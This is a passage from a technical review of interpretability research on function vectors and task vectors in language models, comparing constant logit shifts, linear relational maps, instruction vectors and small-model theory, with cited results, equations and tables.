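With two labels, adding a constant shift to the logits moves the threshold between them. Suppose the logit for "positive" exceeds the logit for "negative" by 2 to 4 on favourable film reviews and by 0.5 to 1.5 on hostile ones. The bare model would answer "positive" for every review, and a shift of 1.75 towards "negative" would classify them all correctly. If the two ranges overlapped, no constant shift could classify every review correctly. Yang and colleagues' linear fit on film reviews is compatible with a vector that works this way, because the fit predicts the change in the final state from the vector alone.

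*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) describes a case with two labels where moving a threshold is not enough. It replaces the in-context examples for questions about images with two learned vectors, a readout vector and a context vector. The readout vector makes the model produce an answer at all. With this vector alone, the model answered "yes" to 45% of the yes/no questions whose correct answer was "no". Adding the context vector lowered this to 26%, while the rate of "yes" on questions whose correct answer was "yes" stayed near 80%. A constant shift towards "no" would normally have lowered both rates.

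On its own, the context vector had little effect on what the model generated. On two datasets, it raised by 10 and 14 percentage points the share of prompts for which the model ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers. But the model generated the correct answer for only 0.3% and 10.5% of the prompts, because its most probable next token was usually not one of the possible answers. The context vector therefore improved the choice among the answers, while the other vector did roughly what the shift does for capitals.

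### What function vectors raise for each query

Todd and colleagues recorded which words gained most when they added a function vector. For each word they measured the change in log-probability. Under a constant shift this change would be

$$\Delta \log p_w(x) = c_w - \kappa(x),$$

where $\kappa(x)$ is the same for all words on a given query, because the probabilities must still sum to one. The difference between two words' gains would then be the same on every query.

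They give two examples for capitals:

| Query | Some of the largest gains (first token of each city's name) | Gains of words from the vector's own projection |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Pretoria 4.7, Johannesburg 4.2, Durban 4.0, Kimberley 3.7 | London 1.3, Moscow 1.1, Paris 1.0 |
| Syria | Damascus 4.9, Raqqa 4.1, Aleppo 3.8 | London 2.2, Moscow 2.1, Paris 2.1 |

When the query was South Africa, "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", gained 3.4 more than "London". If it had also gained 3.4 more than "London" when the query was Syria, it would have gained 5.6, which is more than any word actually gained, so the vector did not have the same effect on both queries. The final normalisation could explain part of the difference by enlarging the gaps the bare model already had between words, but only if the injection made the final state smaller.

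We would also expect different lists from a general push towards capitals. Johannesburg, Durban and Kimberley are not capitals, yet the first tokens of their names gained more than those of London, Moscow and Paris. The vector seems to have raised tokens for cities in the right country. It could do this by making attention heads bring more information about the country to the last position, or by activating neurons that respond to both the country and the task.

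With the antonym vector and the query "static", the words that gained most included "evolving" (4.0), "flexible" (3.8) and "dynamic" (3.7). "Counterpart", which is near the top of the vector's projection, gained only 0.4. With the French vector and the query "wolf", the model gave a wrong answer, but "lou", the start of "loup", gained 6.3. These are selected examples, and a measurement over a whole dataset would be stronger evidence. But they show that even for capitals, where a constant shift could work in principle, the vector's effect can be more specific to the query.

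Accuracy is a weaker test. If a dataset contains both words of every antonym pair and the bare model always repeats its input, a constant shift can give the right answer for one word of each pair and score 50%. The antonym function vector reaches 48.2% accuracy in GPT-J, which alone would not rule out a constant shift.

### Cyclic tasks and word offsets

Word2vec, an early method for representing words as vectors, became known for arithmetic such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Todd and colleagues argue that function vectors are not offsets of this kind. Their argument from antonyms extends to longer cycles, such as the days of the week. An offset that led from each day to the next would return to the starting day after seven steps, so the offset would have to be zero.

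One experiment used vectors for "next item" and "previous item", extracted from lists that mixed days, months, letters and numbers. Without a vector, GPT-J repeated the queries "Sunday", "December" and "z". With the "next item" vector it answered "Monday", "January" and "a", and with the "previous item" vector it answered "Saturday", "November" and "y". Both vectors considerably improved accuracy in GPT-J and all sizes of Llama 2.

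Constant shifts of the logits also cannot perform both tasks on all seven days, even with a different shift for each task and whatever the bare logits are. A shift that always gave the next day would require the bare logits of the next days, summed over the week, to exceed those of the previous days, while a shift that always gave the previous day would require the opposite. The published examples cover only Sunday and Monday, so they do not establish that both vectors work on the whole week.

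Lists of countries provide a similar test with only two queries. One list begins with Italy and ends with France, and the other is the same list reversed. When the task is to name the first country's capital, the correct answer is "Rome" for the original list and "Paris" for the reversed one. When the task is to name the last country's capital, the answers are swapped. Constant shifts can get at most three of these four answers right. If a dataset contained every list in both orders, their average accuracy on the two tasks could not exceed 75%.

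Function vectors for such lists are the ones that Todd and colleagues added and subtracted to create new tasks. For the capital of the last country, the composed vector did much better than the extracted one in GPT-J but worse in Llama 2 13B:

| Task | Model | Composed vector | Extracted vector | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the last country | GPT-J | 60% | 15% | 32% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 37% | 73% | 86% |
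| | Llama 2 70B | 94% | 91% | 81% |
| Antonym of the last word | GPT-J | 7% | 2% | 25% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 17% | 26% | 53% |
| | Llama 2 70B | 47% | 43% | 67% |
| French translation of the last word | GPT-J | 6% | 16% | 45% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 12% | 32% | 75% |
| | Llama 2 70B | 17% | 13% | 84% |

GPT-J's striking result is partly due to a poor extracted vector, since 15% is less than half of what the model achieved with examples. In Llama 2 70B, both vectors worked for capitals, but neither worked for translation. Successful composition is evidence that the readout is roughly linear in the vector, but it does not show that the vector has the same effect on every query. For example, to give the capital of the last country in a list, the model has to choose the country based on the list's order.

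### Relations that are not one-to-one

The best evidence that a fixed update can lead to different answers comes from Merullo and colleagues, who transplanted MLP outputs in a task about capitals. Merullo and colleagues suggest that models use this mechanism only for one-to-one relations, where each input has its own output. Static word embeddings have a similar limitation. If adding the same offset to "Argentina" and "Mexico" gave exactly "Spanish" in both cases, the two countries would need the same embedding.

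The evidence for the limitation comes from the logit lens. Merullo and colleagues checked whether, for six more relations in GPT-2 Medium, the query word rose towards the top of the ranking before the answer replaced it, as "Poland" did before "Warsaw". It did not for the three relations that are not one-to-one (animal to category, name to nationality and country to language). The model was right on over 70% of names and countries, so failure at the task does not fully explain the missing pattern. The pattern did appear for turning "able" into "unable" and for third-person verbs, and sometimes for plurals.

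Merullo and colleagues did not show that a transplanted update fails on the other relations. A constant shift of the logits can handle several queries that share an answer, as in sentiment classification. The missing stage may mean that the model reaches the answer in another way. They speculate that attention heads copy the plain query word only when earlier layers have not already added the relevant facts to that word's state. If the state at "Argentina" already contains "Spanish", a head could copy the language directly, and "Argentina" would never need to become the top-ranked token.

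Unlike ordinary antonym tasks, the "able" to "unable" task runs in only one direction. No query requires removing "un-", so making all words that begin with "un-" more likely does not conflict with any query.

### Arithmetic after a linear transformation

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found that offsets work much better after a suitable transformation of the hidden states. They started from concept induction heads, attention heads that copy a word's meaning instead of its exact spelling. They added up the OV circuits of the 80 strongest such heads in Llama 2 7B,

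$$L = \sum_{(\ell,k)\in C} W_{OV}^{\ell k},$$

and applied $L$ to hidden states taken from prompts such as "She travelled to Athens". To test the arithmetic, they computed

$$L h_{\text{Athens}} - L h_{\text{Greece}} + L h_{\text{China}}$$

and checked whether the nearest word was "Beijing". The transformation raised the accuracy of such arithmetic from 47% to 80%. On capitals, this was about as accurate as the model itself with five examples. Heads that copy exact tokens gave a transformation that worked better for changes of spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing.

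The matrix $L$ has full rank, but keeping only the largest 256 of its 4,096 directions did not reduce accuracy on the main tasks. Raw hidden states contain much besides meaning, such as spelling, which can obscure the relation between two meanings.

The result suggests how adding a fixed vector could produce a sum near a different answer for each country. If a head copies the meaning of "China" to the arrow, and the task vector supplies the offset from countries to capitals, their sum lies near "Beijing". The vector would still contribute the same offset for every query. However, Feucht and colleagues did not inject a task vector, and they searched for the nearest word only among the words in the dataset, not the full vocabulary.

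Offsets still fail for opposites because, as Feucht and colleagues point out, *possible* − *impossible* would have to equal *impossible* − *possible*, whatever matrix is applied before the subtraction. Offsets also often failed on tasks that map many words to one answer, such as finding a word's first letter.

### A linear map for each relation

A relation-specific matrix can map a word to its opposite. If one coordinate of the query's state is +1 for "hot" and −1 for "cold", multiplying it by −1 exchanges them. The maps that Hernandez and colleagues estimated can do this because each relation has its own matrix $W_t$. They have the form $\beta W_t s + b_t$, where $s$ is the state at the query word and the multiplier $\beta$ strengthens the term that depends on $s$.

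In GPT-J, the map for capitals gave the same first word as the model for 84% to 87% of countries, depending on how the prompt worded the question. The map for superlatives agreed with the model for 92% to 93% of adjectives, but the map for occupations agreed for only 41% to 46% of people. On company CEOs, no linear method exceeded 6%, even though the model correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The relations with the lowest agreement tended to have names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many such names for one layer to encode linearly.

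Setting $\beta$ to zero leaves only the constant, which predicts the same word for every query. Averaged over all relations, it agreed with the model 17% of the time. The ordinary linear approximation, with $\beta = 1$, reached 43%, and the best multipliers reached 59%. If the map were linear, the average Jacobian would predict changes in the output exactly, without a multiplier. For capitals, the real change in the output between two countries was about four times what the Jacobian predicted, though the predicted direction was accurate enough to pick the right city. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the error to layer normalisation.

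They also tested the maps causally. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, for example, they used an approximate inverse of $W_t$ to calculate how to change the state at his name. On average, such edits succeeded in 81% of cases, which is more often than the maps agreed with the model. A map can therefore give a useful direction for an edit even where it does not predict the answer.

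Their maps, estimated from prompts with examples, also worked about as well on states from prompts that contained only the query word. The state at "Italy" therefore seems to hold the necessary information even when nothing in the prompt indicates the task. In another test they tried to mislead GPT-J, for instance by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo. The model almost never gave the true answer on these prompts, but applying the relation's map to the state at the last mention of the subject produced the true answer as the top word 54% of the time.

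Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, investigated why the maps work for some relations and not others. In OLMo-3-7B, the map matched the model 87.5% of the time on capitals but only 7.5% on people's fathers. They built an "entity lens" that uses no information about the relation. For a country, it averages Jacobians computed for other countries with the prompt "{} is known for" and applies the average to that country's state.

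For each relation, they scored how highly the lens ranked the model's answers. The lens put the correct capital among its top five words for 42% of 24 countries, and the correct father for 1% of people. Across 28 relations, the score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how well the relation's own map worked. They conclude that how well a relation can be decoded linearly depends largely on what the query's state already contains.

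This makes a simple readout more plausible for capitals than for fathers. If a general-purpose map already makes "Paris" prominent for France, the task vector may need to do little more than favour capitals over other associations, such as wine or the Eiffel Tower. For fathers, the model has to produce an answer that the person's state does not make prominent.

The correlation does not account for some important cases. The lens score is low for the gender associated with a name, but the map works well because there are only two possible answers. For universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can match that token without identifying any university. Rohweder and colleagues also chose each map's layer and multiplier using the same subjects they used to score it, which probably makes the maps look somewhat better than they are.

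Neither group injected a task vector, so it remains open whether one sets up such a map.

### Instruction vectors as circuit selectors

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, propose that task representations change which pathway processes the query. They studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on tasks stated as instructions. Some tasks shared queries, so the instruction determined whether the model should give an adjective's comparative or its antonym, or whether it should name an animal's colour or say if the animal can fly.

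To locate the representation, they saved the state at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop, and called it an instruction vector. They then ran the query after a meaningless filler token and replaced the filler's state with the saved one, at one layer or two. On the flying task, patching layers 3 and 7 together improved the rank of the correct answer much more than patching either layer alone.

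They describe the vectors as superadditive, which means that the joint effect is at least the sum of the separate effects:

$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j).$$

This held in all their models and tasks, and they infer that the layers interact nonlinearly. Yet a linear probe identified the task stated in an instruction with over 98% accuracy, so a representation can be easy to separate linearly and still have nonlinear effects.

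Superadditivity is weaker evidence than it seems that the readout depends on the query. One measure used to show it is the reciprocal rank, which rises by only 0.09 when an answer moves from 100th to 10th place but by 0.9 when it moves from 10th to first, so two equal contributions to the logits can look superadditive. The same effect appears in the logits themselves, which avoids that problem, but even a linear network could produce it there.

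Suppose the layer-3 patch changes the answer's logit by $A$ through what the query tokens receive from the filler in layers 3 to 6, and by $B'$ through what they receive from layer 7 onwards. The layer-7 patch changes it by $B$. Patching both gives $A + B$, because the second patch overwrites what the first produced at layer 7. The separate effects sum to $A + B' + B$, which is smaller than $A + B$ whenever $B'$ is negative. $B'$ could be negative because the rest of the instruction is missing when the model continues from the layer-3 patch.

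The claim about pathways comes from a separate method that changes nothing in the model. For a given prompt, Bigoulaeva and colleagues write each MLP as a matrix,

$$m = W_{out}\,D\,W_{in}\,h ,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that records how the nonlinearity acts on that input. With a simple on-off nonlinearity, $D$ has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. Treating the normalisation in the same way and holding the attention weights fixed makes the forward pass a sum of linear paths from input tokens to the output.

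The number of paths is enormous, so they followed each head only to the token it attended to most. They then kept the paths that, on their own, ranked the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. More of these paths started at the end of the instruction than at other tokens. In the flying task, however, the instruction has two sentences, and the most paths started at the full stop after the first.

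Bigoulaeva and colleagues counted how often each attention head took part in paths that began at the end of the instruction. Across tasks, the active heads were nearly the same in the first two layers but differed in later layers. They conclude that a shared early circuit forms the instruction vector, which then acts as a circuit selector by determining the later pathways.

Some of the difference has a simpler explanation. A path counts only if it favours the correct answer, and the two tasks have different answers for the same word, so heads that promote "hotter" may differ from heads that promote "cold" even if the vector has not selected anything. Which later heads the search finds also depends on details of the method. When the search followed the two most attended tokens instead of one, the overlap between the sets of active heads within a single adjective task was 81% to 91% in the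 first two layers, but only 24% to 48% in the last two.

The path tracing covers only the 1-billion-parameter models. Switching off the later heads specific to one task and checking that the model can still do the other task would test selection more directly. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the operation by replacing antonym features with synonym features, the answer for the same operand changed, but they did not trace paths through individual heads in that experiment.

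### How far instructions resemble examples

Unlike a task vector, an instruction vector also comes before the query, so the model can use it while processing the query word. A task vector is injected at the arrow, after the query word, so it cannot affect the state at that word.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions and examples more directly by applying Todd and colleagues' method to both, building function vectors from the 20 most important heads in each case. Vectors built from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

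The top 20 heads for instructions and for examples were mostly different, with seven shared in the two tested versions of Llama 3.2 3B and only four in those of Llama 3.1 8B. The outputs of the shared heads were more alike in later layers. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, but in some cases adding the same vector twice worked just as well, so a stronger intervention may explain some of the benefit.

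Given these results, findings about instruction vectors may not apply to vectors extracted from examples. Similar outputs from shared heads in late layers would be consistent with a common readout, but the comparison is more about how the vectors form than how later layers use them.

### Switching which fact the model reads

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, come closer to showing selection by an injected vector. Their prompts state whether points are connected, for example A to B and B to C. One instruction asks about the first connection and another about the second. The task vector is the difference between the mean activations under the two instructions. They added it in an early layer, at the part of the instruction that specifies the connection and at all later tokens, without changing the written instruction.

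In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, the vector switched which fact the models used for the answer. A constant shift cannot do this, even with only two possible answers. The answer has to change from "true" to "false" when only the first connection is present, and from "false" to "true" when only the second is present, so the same vector has to move the two logits in opposite directions on different queries.

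Mohapatra and Bassett also changed one fact at a time and measured how much each attention head's output at the last token changed. After the injection, the same heads responded to different facts than before, and this shift grew with depth across the network. We would expect this if the vector selected which fact to use.

They then tested whether it also altered how one head affects another. For each prompt they perturbed an earlier head in two directions $a_k$, recorded the responses $b_k$ of a later head, and built the map

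$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{b_k a_k^\top}{\lVert a_k\rVert^2}.$$

Researchers mapped the connection between the earlier and later heads twice, once with the vector and once without it, and used the maps to predict how the later head would respond to a new change in the facts. If the vector had not changed the connection, the two maps would have been about the same. Using the map for the right condition instead of the average of the two maps reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma, but by only 5.0% in Qwen. Selection in Qwen may therefore depend mainly on which facts reach the earlier head, with little change in what happens afterwards.

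The task is simpler than naming capitals because the prompt contains the relevant facts and attention heads can retrieve them. The injection also covers several tokens, which gives the vector more ways to redirect attention than injecting at a single arrow would. A comparable test for recalled facts could inject capital and currency vectors for the same countries and check whether the same later heads and MLPs pass on different facts about each country.

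## Proofs and small trained models

In simple settings, researchers can prove what a readout computes or train a network small enough to inspect in full, whereas in a large model they have to infer the readout from interventions that disturb many components at once. The readouts found in these simple settings range from a constant shift to a nonlinear lookup. Much of the difference comes from researchers' assumptions about where the model stores the link between a query and its answer.

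### When adding the vector is enough

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, assume that the query's own vector contains this link. Each task $k$ has a direction $a_k$ that its answers share and a direction $b_k$ that tells them apart. Leaving noise and other meanings aside, a query word $x$ and its answer $y$ are

$$x = 0.1\,a_k \pm b_k, \qquad y = a_k \pm b_k ,$$

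with the same sign in both. For capitals, $a_k$ might stand for "capital city", $+b_k$ for what France and Paris have in common, and $-b_k$ for what Japan and Tokyo have in common. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Adding the task direction to the query then nearly gives the answer:

$$x + a_k = 1.1\,a_k \pm b_k \approx y .$$

The model has one attention layer, which scales its output to length 1 and adds it to the query's vector. A word's logit is the inner product of this sum with the word's own vector, and all word vectors have the same length. If that length is 1 and the query is $0.1a_k + b_k$, the query alone gives logits of 1.00 for the query word, 0.78 for the right answer and −0.64 for the other answer. Adding $a_k$ raises both answers by 0.71 but the query word by only 0.10, so the right answer then has the highest logit.

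This is a constant shift, and it works because the right answer already ranks far above the other one when the model is given only the query. Antonyms don't fit the data model, which always gives query words and answers different vectors.

Bu and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can find this solution, provided that the dimension is large, the training data are plentiful, and the noise and initial weights are small. The training data must consist of questions in which one token carries the task direction, as "capital" might in "What is the capital of France?". Calling the attention output $h_0$, they show that

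$$\cos(h_0, a_k) = \Theta(1), \qquad \cos(h_0, u) = o(1)$$

for every other direction $u$ in the data model. The output's alignment with the right task direction stays above some fixed level, while its alignment with everything else becomes negligible. Test error can then be as small as desired, and a vector from one prompt also works when added to other queries of the same task.

Training on lists of word–answer pairs gives a worse result. The attention output then also contains some of $b_k$, and in a simulation the test error stayed at about 0.2. For example, if the output is an equal mixture of $a_k$ and $b_k$ and the query is $0.1a_k - b_k$, the top word is the one whose vector is $a_k$ alone, as if the model answered "capital" instead of "Tokyo".

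The model has no layers after the addition, so the theorem describes only the last step of a readout. It is a plausible account of the late MLP outputs that Merullo and colleagues moved between prompts in GPT-2, but it fits function vectors poorly, because they work best when injected much earlier and fail in late layers. Bu and colleagues limit their claims to some factual-recall tasks with one-token answers.

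### Promoting a category and filtering by subject

A constant shift can also work when the vectors for a subject and its attributes have nothing in common. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues prove this in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) for a single attention layer in which all the word vectors are perpendicular to each other. In their example, the prompt pairs Niagara Falls with Canada and the Colosseum with Italy, then ends with the Parthenon.

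One head attends to the answers in the examples and promotes every attribute of the same type, which here means every country. Another head attends to the query and lowers every attribute that does not belong to it. Writing $e_u$ for the direction of word $u$, their sum is

$$f = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{countries}} e_u \;-\; \sum_{u \,\notin\, \text{facts about the Parthenon}} e_u ,$$

where both sums cover only attribute words. "Greece" gets a logit of 1. Other countries get 0, as do other facts about the Parthenon, such as the year it was built. Unrelated attributes get −1.

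The head that promotes countries has the same effect on the logits for every landmark, so its output is a task vector. The other head's OV circuit stores the facts and works the same way whatever the task is. A model with this structure could answer correctly for any assignment of facts to subjects.

Vasudeva and colleagues show that a few steps of gradient descent can produce approximately these weights, if the model can already recall facts from sentences that name the relation. The training pairs can leave out some subjects but must include every attribute. When the researchers trained a three-head model on sentences that name the relation, two of its heads closely matched the predicted roles.

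They also trained a two-layer transformer on 256 subjects with eight attributes each. After it had learned the facts, its accuracy at answering from example pairs was still close to zero. After fine-tuning on half of the subjects, it also answered correctly for the other half. Replacing the second layer's attention output with a mixture of two average task vectors moved the answer from one type of attribute towards the other. The averages cover many subjects, so information about the particular subject must reach the output by another route. The experiment doesn't show whether the network still combines the task vector and the subject information by simple addition.

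Ablations by Merullo and colleagues suggest that late MLPs in language models supply much of the recalled information, so the facts may not be in an attention head, though the division of labour could still be similar. But a head that promotes all capitals equally would not explain why Todd and colleagues' vector promoted South African cities more than London or Paris when the query was South Africa.

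### The vector as a single demonstration

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that an injected vector works like a single example made by combining the original ones. They study a transformer without MLPs or softmax, using examples that follow a linear rule $y_i = Wx_i$. Each example takes three tokens, with an empty token in the middle for the arrow between input and output.

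They show that the training loss has critical points, where the gradient vanishes, at which the first layer writes a weighted sum of the examples at each arrow. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and outputs of the examples, and $\beta$ contains the weights, the vector is

$$\theta = \begin{bmatrix} X\beta \\ Y\beta \end{bmatrix}$$

up to scaling. This doesn't prove that training has to end at such a point, but the weights they obtained by training have a similar structure.

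Injecting $\theta$ gives the model one artificial example, with input $X\beta$ and output $Y\beta$. A linear attention layer estimates the rule by adding up the products $y_i x_i^\top$ over the examples. With only one example, the estimate and the prediction for a query $x$ are

$$\hat W = Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top, \qquad \hat y = \hat W x = \big((X\beta)^\top x\big)\, Y\beta .$$

The factor in brackets is a single number, so $\hat W$ has rank one. Every prediction lies along the direction $Y\beta$, and the query determines only the prediction's size and sign.

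Such a matrix cannot swap two different words unless their vectors are exact opposites. If $\hat Wx = y$ and $\hat Wy = x$, both vectors are multiples of $Y\beta$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $\hat W$ again gives $x = c^2x$, so $c$ is either 1 or −1.

Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that task vectors would fail on tasks that mix a mapping with its inverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C". They tested this in Llama-7B, using ten examples per prompt. The table gives a selection of their results:

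| Task | Vector, forward | Vector, reverse | Vector, both mixed | Examples, both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English to French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| English to Italian | 78% | 74% | 47% | 70% |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 98% | 100% |
| Antonym | – | – | 73% | 83% |

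The vectors worked for each direction alone but not for the mixture. In the letter task, they led to the right letter but often in the wrong case. Dong and colleagues regard copying ($y = x$) and antonyms ($y = -x$) as the two exceptions that the theory permits.

### Why the rank limit does not explain the failures

The rank limit is too strict to describe Llama. If every prediction lay along one direction, the unembedding could rank only two words first, one for positive multiples of that direction and one for negative multiples. Yet the task vector for upper case reached 91% accuracy across 26 letters. The theory also allows nonlinear features of the query to replace $x$, but the prediction would still lie along $Y\beta$.

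The exceptions don't apply to these tasks either. A rank-one matrix can copy only vectors that lie along $Y\beta$, so it could copy the whole alphabet only if all the letters' vectors were multiples of one another. The result about swapping covers only one pair of words, and each task contains many pairs.

A constant shift would also fail to swap upper and lower case if the bare model tends to repeat its input. That tendency would explain the success at copying, since a model that already repeats its input needs no change, but it doesn't easily explain a score of 73% on antonyms.

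The failure could also come from how the vector forms. Dong and colleagues take it from the model's state at an arrow that follows a particular query. If that query is "D", the state may represent "make this lower case" instead of "swap the case", and injecting it would give the wrong case for about half the letters. Training a vector by gradient descent on the mixed task could distinguish these explanations. If the trained vector swapped case in both directions, the later layers would not be the cause of the failure.

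The comparison with one example is also inexact in practice. In small linear transformers, the accuracy of task vectors closely tracked that of prompts with one example. In Llama-13B, the vector did much better on three of four ordinary types of task:

| Type of task | One example, no vector | Vector, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| Algorithmic | 73.7% | 86.2% |
| Translation | 57.8% | 73.5% |
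| Linguistic | 56.2% | 85.2% |

These figures don't refute the account, because an artificial example that combines ten real ones might be better than any single real one. Injecting separate vectors at every arrow of a prompt with examples should give the model several artificial examples and so raise the rank. On the mixed tasks, this improved accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points over replacing the last arrow alone.

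### Looking up the answer from task and query

Some small networks learn tasks that a constant shift cannot perform. In one common setting, each task is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The current state plays the part of the query. Let $P_k(b \mid a)$ be the probability that state $b$ follows state $a$ in chain $k$. A constant shift could turn correct predictions for chain 1 into correct predictions for chain 2 only if

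$$\log P_2(b \mid a) - \log P_1(b \mid a) = c_b - \kappa_a$$

for all pairs of states, where $c_b$ is the shift for state $b$, and $\kappa_a$ keeps the probabilities summing to one. Chains with independently chosen random rows will almost never satisfy this equation, so the vector's effect has to depend on the current state.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* traces how a two-layer transformer predicts the next state in chains with ten states. When the training set contains few chains, the network memorises them. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and the second layer's attention heads average these codes into a task vector $\varphi$. The second MLP then predicts the next state from the current state $s$ and $\varphi$, using a function $\psi(s,\varphi)$.

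Copying $\varphi$ from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another made the network use the first chain's transition probabilities, but it still took the current state from the second sequence. The second MLP is therefore a lookup keyed on both task and query. Researchers have not yet isolated this kind of lookup for injected vectors in large models.

The lookup is also the part that limits how much the network can memorise. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one hidden layer from the decoding MLP cut the number of chains the circuit could usefully memorise to about a tenth, while adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference.

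With more than about 94 chains, the network first learns a different method that uses induction heads. These attention heads find earlier occurrences of the current state and copy what followed them, so the method needs no task vector. With enough further training, the network switches from this method to memorising, unless there are more than roughly 7,000 chains. A language model may likewise have some in-context abilities that do not use a task vector.

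Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, prove that two more transformer blocks are enough for a lookup of this kind. They assume that the hidden state is a sum,

$$h = \mu + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\theta_k + \nu_s ,$$

where $\mu$ is an average state, $\alpha_k$ is the probability of task $k$ given the context, $\theta_k$ is its task vector, and $\nu_s$ encodes the current token $s$. The correct prediction is then the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by $\alpha_k$.

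The MLP in the first added block has one neuron for each pair of a task $k$ and a token $a$. Such a neuron could, for example, compute

$$\max\big(0,\ \alpha_k + \mathbf{1}[s=a] - 1\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[s=a]$ is 1 if the current token is $a$ and 0 otherwise. The result is $\alpha_k$ for token $a$ and zero for any other, so the neuron can add the right prediction with the right weight. The second block takes logarithms, which the final softmax reverses. The proof leaves out layer normalisation and shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

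A large model could hardly use a separate neuron for each pair of token and task. With 50,000 tokens and 100 tasks, it would need 5 million neurons in one layer, far more than GPT-J has. It would have to share neurons across tasks and words, as a linear map from countries to capitals would.

Yan and colleagues also measured when task and token stop being a simple sum in six-layer networks trained on three tasks. They took the variation in the hidden state that depends on the task and the current token, and calculated how much of it no sum of separate task and token effects could reproduce. One network predicted rolls of biased dice, where the current roll has no bearing on the next. Another predicted Markov chains:

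| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov chains | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

Some interaction is unavoidable in the last layer of the Markov network, because the correct logits contain it. The measured interaction builds up over several layers, after the task vector has formed. In the dice network, where the task alone determines the prediction, the interaction stays close to zero throughout.

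Changing the task part of the hidden state also changed the output as expected. When Yan and colleagues replaced that part with random mixtures of the three vectors, the divergence between the Markov network's output and the prediction for that mixture was 0.06, compared with 0.23 without the replacement. They also examined Todd and colleagues' word tasks in 12 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters. Task information was clearest in the middle layers in all but one. They did not intervene on these models.

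In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, the MLPs before the last layer of deeper networks also use a rough estimate of the task to determine what information to collect from the examples next. The final MLP then applies the finished estimate to the query. With only an injected vector, the prompt has no examples to collect information from, so only the final step should matter. The theory therefore doesn't explain why function vectors in language models need so many later layers.

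### Whether training produces a usable vector

A network can learn from examples without forming any single vector that works when injected. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that trained vectors directly, studied this with small GPT-2-style models in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. In their main task, the answer is $y = w\cdot x$, where $x$ is a list of six numbers and $w$ defines the task.

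A three-layer model formed a usable task vector, mostly in the second layer. Injecting it into a prompt containing only the query gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. Changing the task from $w$ to $w'$ changes the answer by $(w'-w)\cdot x$, which depends on the query, so the remaining layer must approximately multiply the vector by the query.

Yang, Lin and colleagues inject the vector at a placeholder before the query, which helps because the query's position can attend to it directly. When the model works from examples, each input likewise attends mainly to the output before it in one second-layer head, and the model stores task information at that output. They found no usable vector when the prompts had a separator between input and output, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. In Dong and colleagues' linear models, by contrast, vectors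 form at these separators. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that language models can use the arrow's meaning as a cue to summarise the task, whereas the arrow has no meaning for a model trained from scratch.

Deeper models learned the same task from examples, but their vectors were less useful. With eight layers, injecting the vector was hardly better than guessing, probably because information about the task was spread over several layers. Yang, Lin and colleagues then added a second term to the training loss:

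$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{examples}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{injected vector}} .$$

The second term is the error on a query without examples after the vector is injected at a chosen layer. With this training, the vector worked almost as well as examples, unless the chosen layer was among the first few. The later layers can therefore learn to use a single vector even when ordinary training does not teach them to.

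The eight-layer result does not apply directly to large language models, which have 28 to 80 layers and form usable vectors without the extra term. Their training data contain many kinds of task, and a relation such as country to capital may be easier to hold in one place than the six continuous numbers that define a regression task.

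## Whether an injected vector is read like the model's own task state

When a function vector makes a model produce the right past tense, the later layers may be doing what they do for a prompt with examples, or they may be producing the same word through a process they never otherwise use. Accuracy alone can't show which is happening. Shih and colleagues first built a case where they could show that an edited activation acts as the model's own state, then ran related tests on function vectors.

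### An edit that the model computes from

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle with eight states, each made up of one of four positions and a hidden bit. The position depends only on which moves have occurred, but the hidden bit also depends on their order. The puzzle has two versions, with rules taken from the mathematical groups $Q_8$ and $D_8$. The model learned to write the state after every move before giving its final answer.

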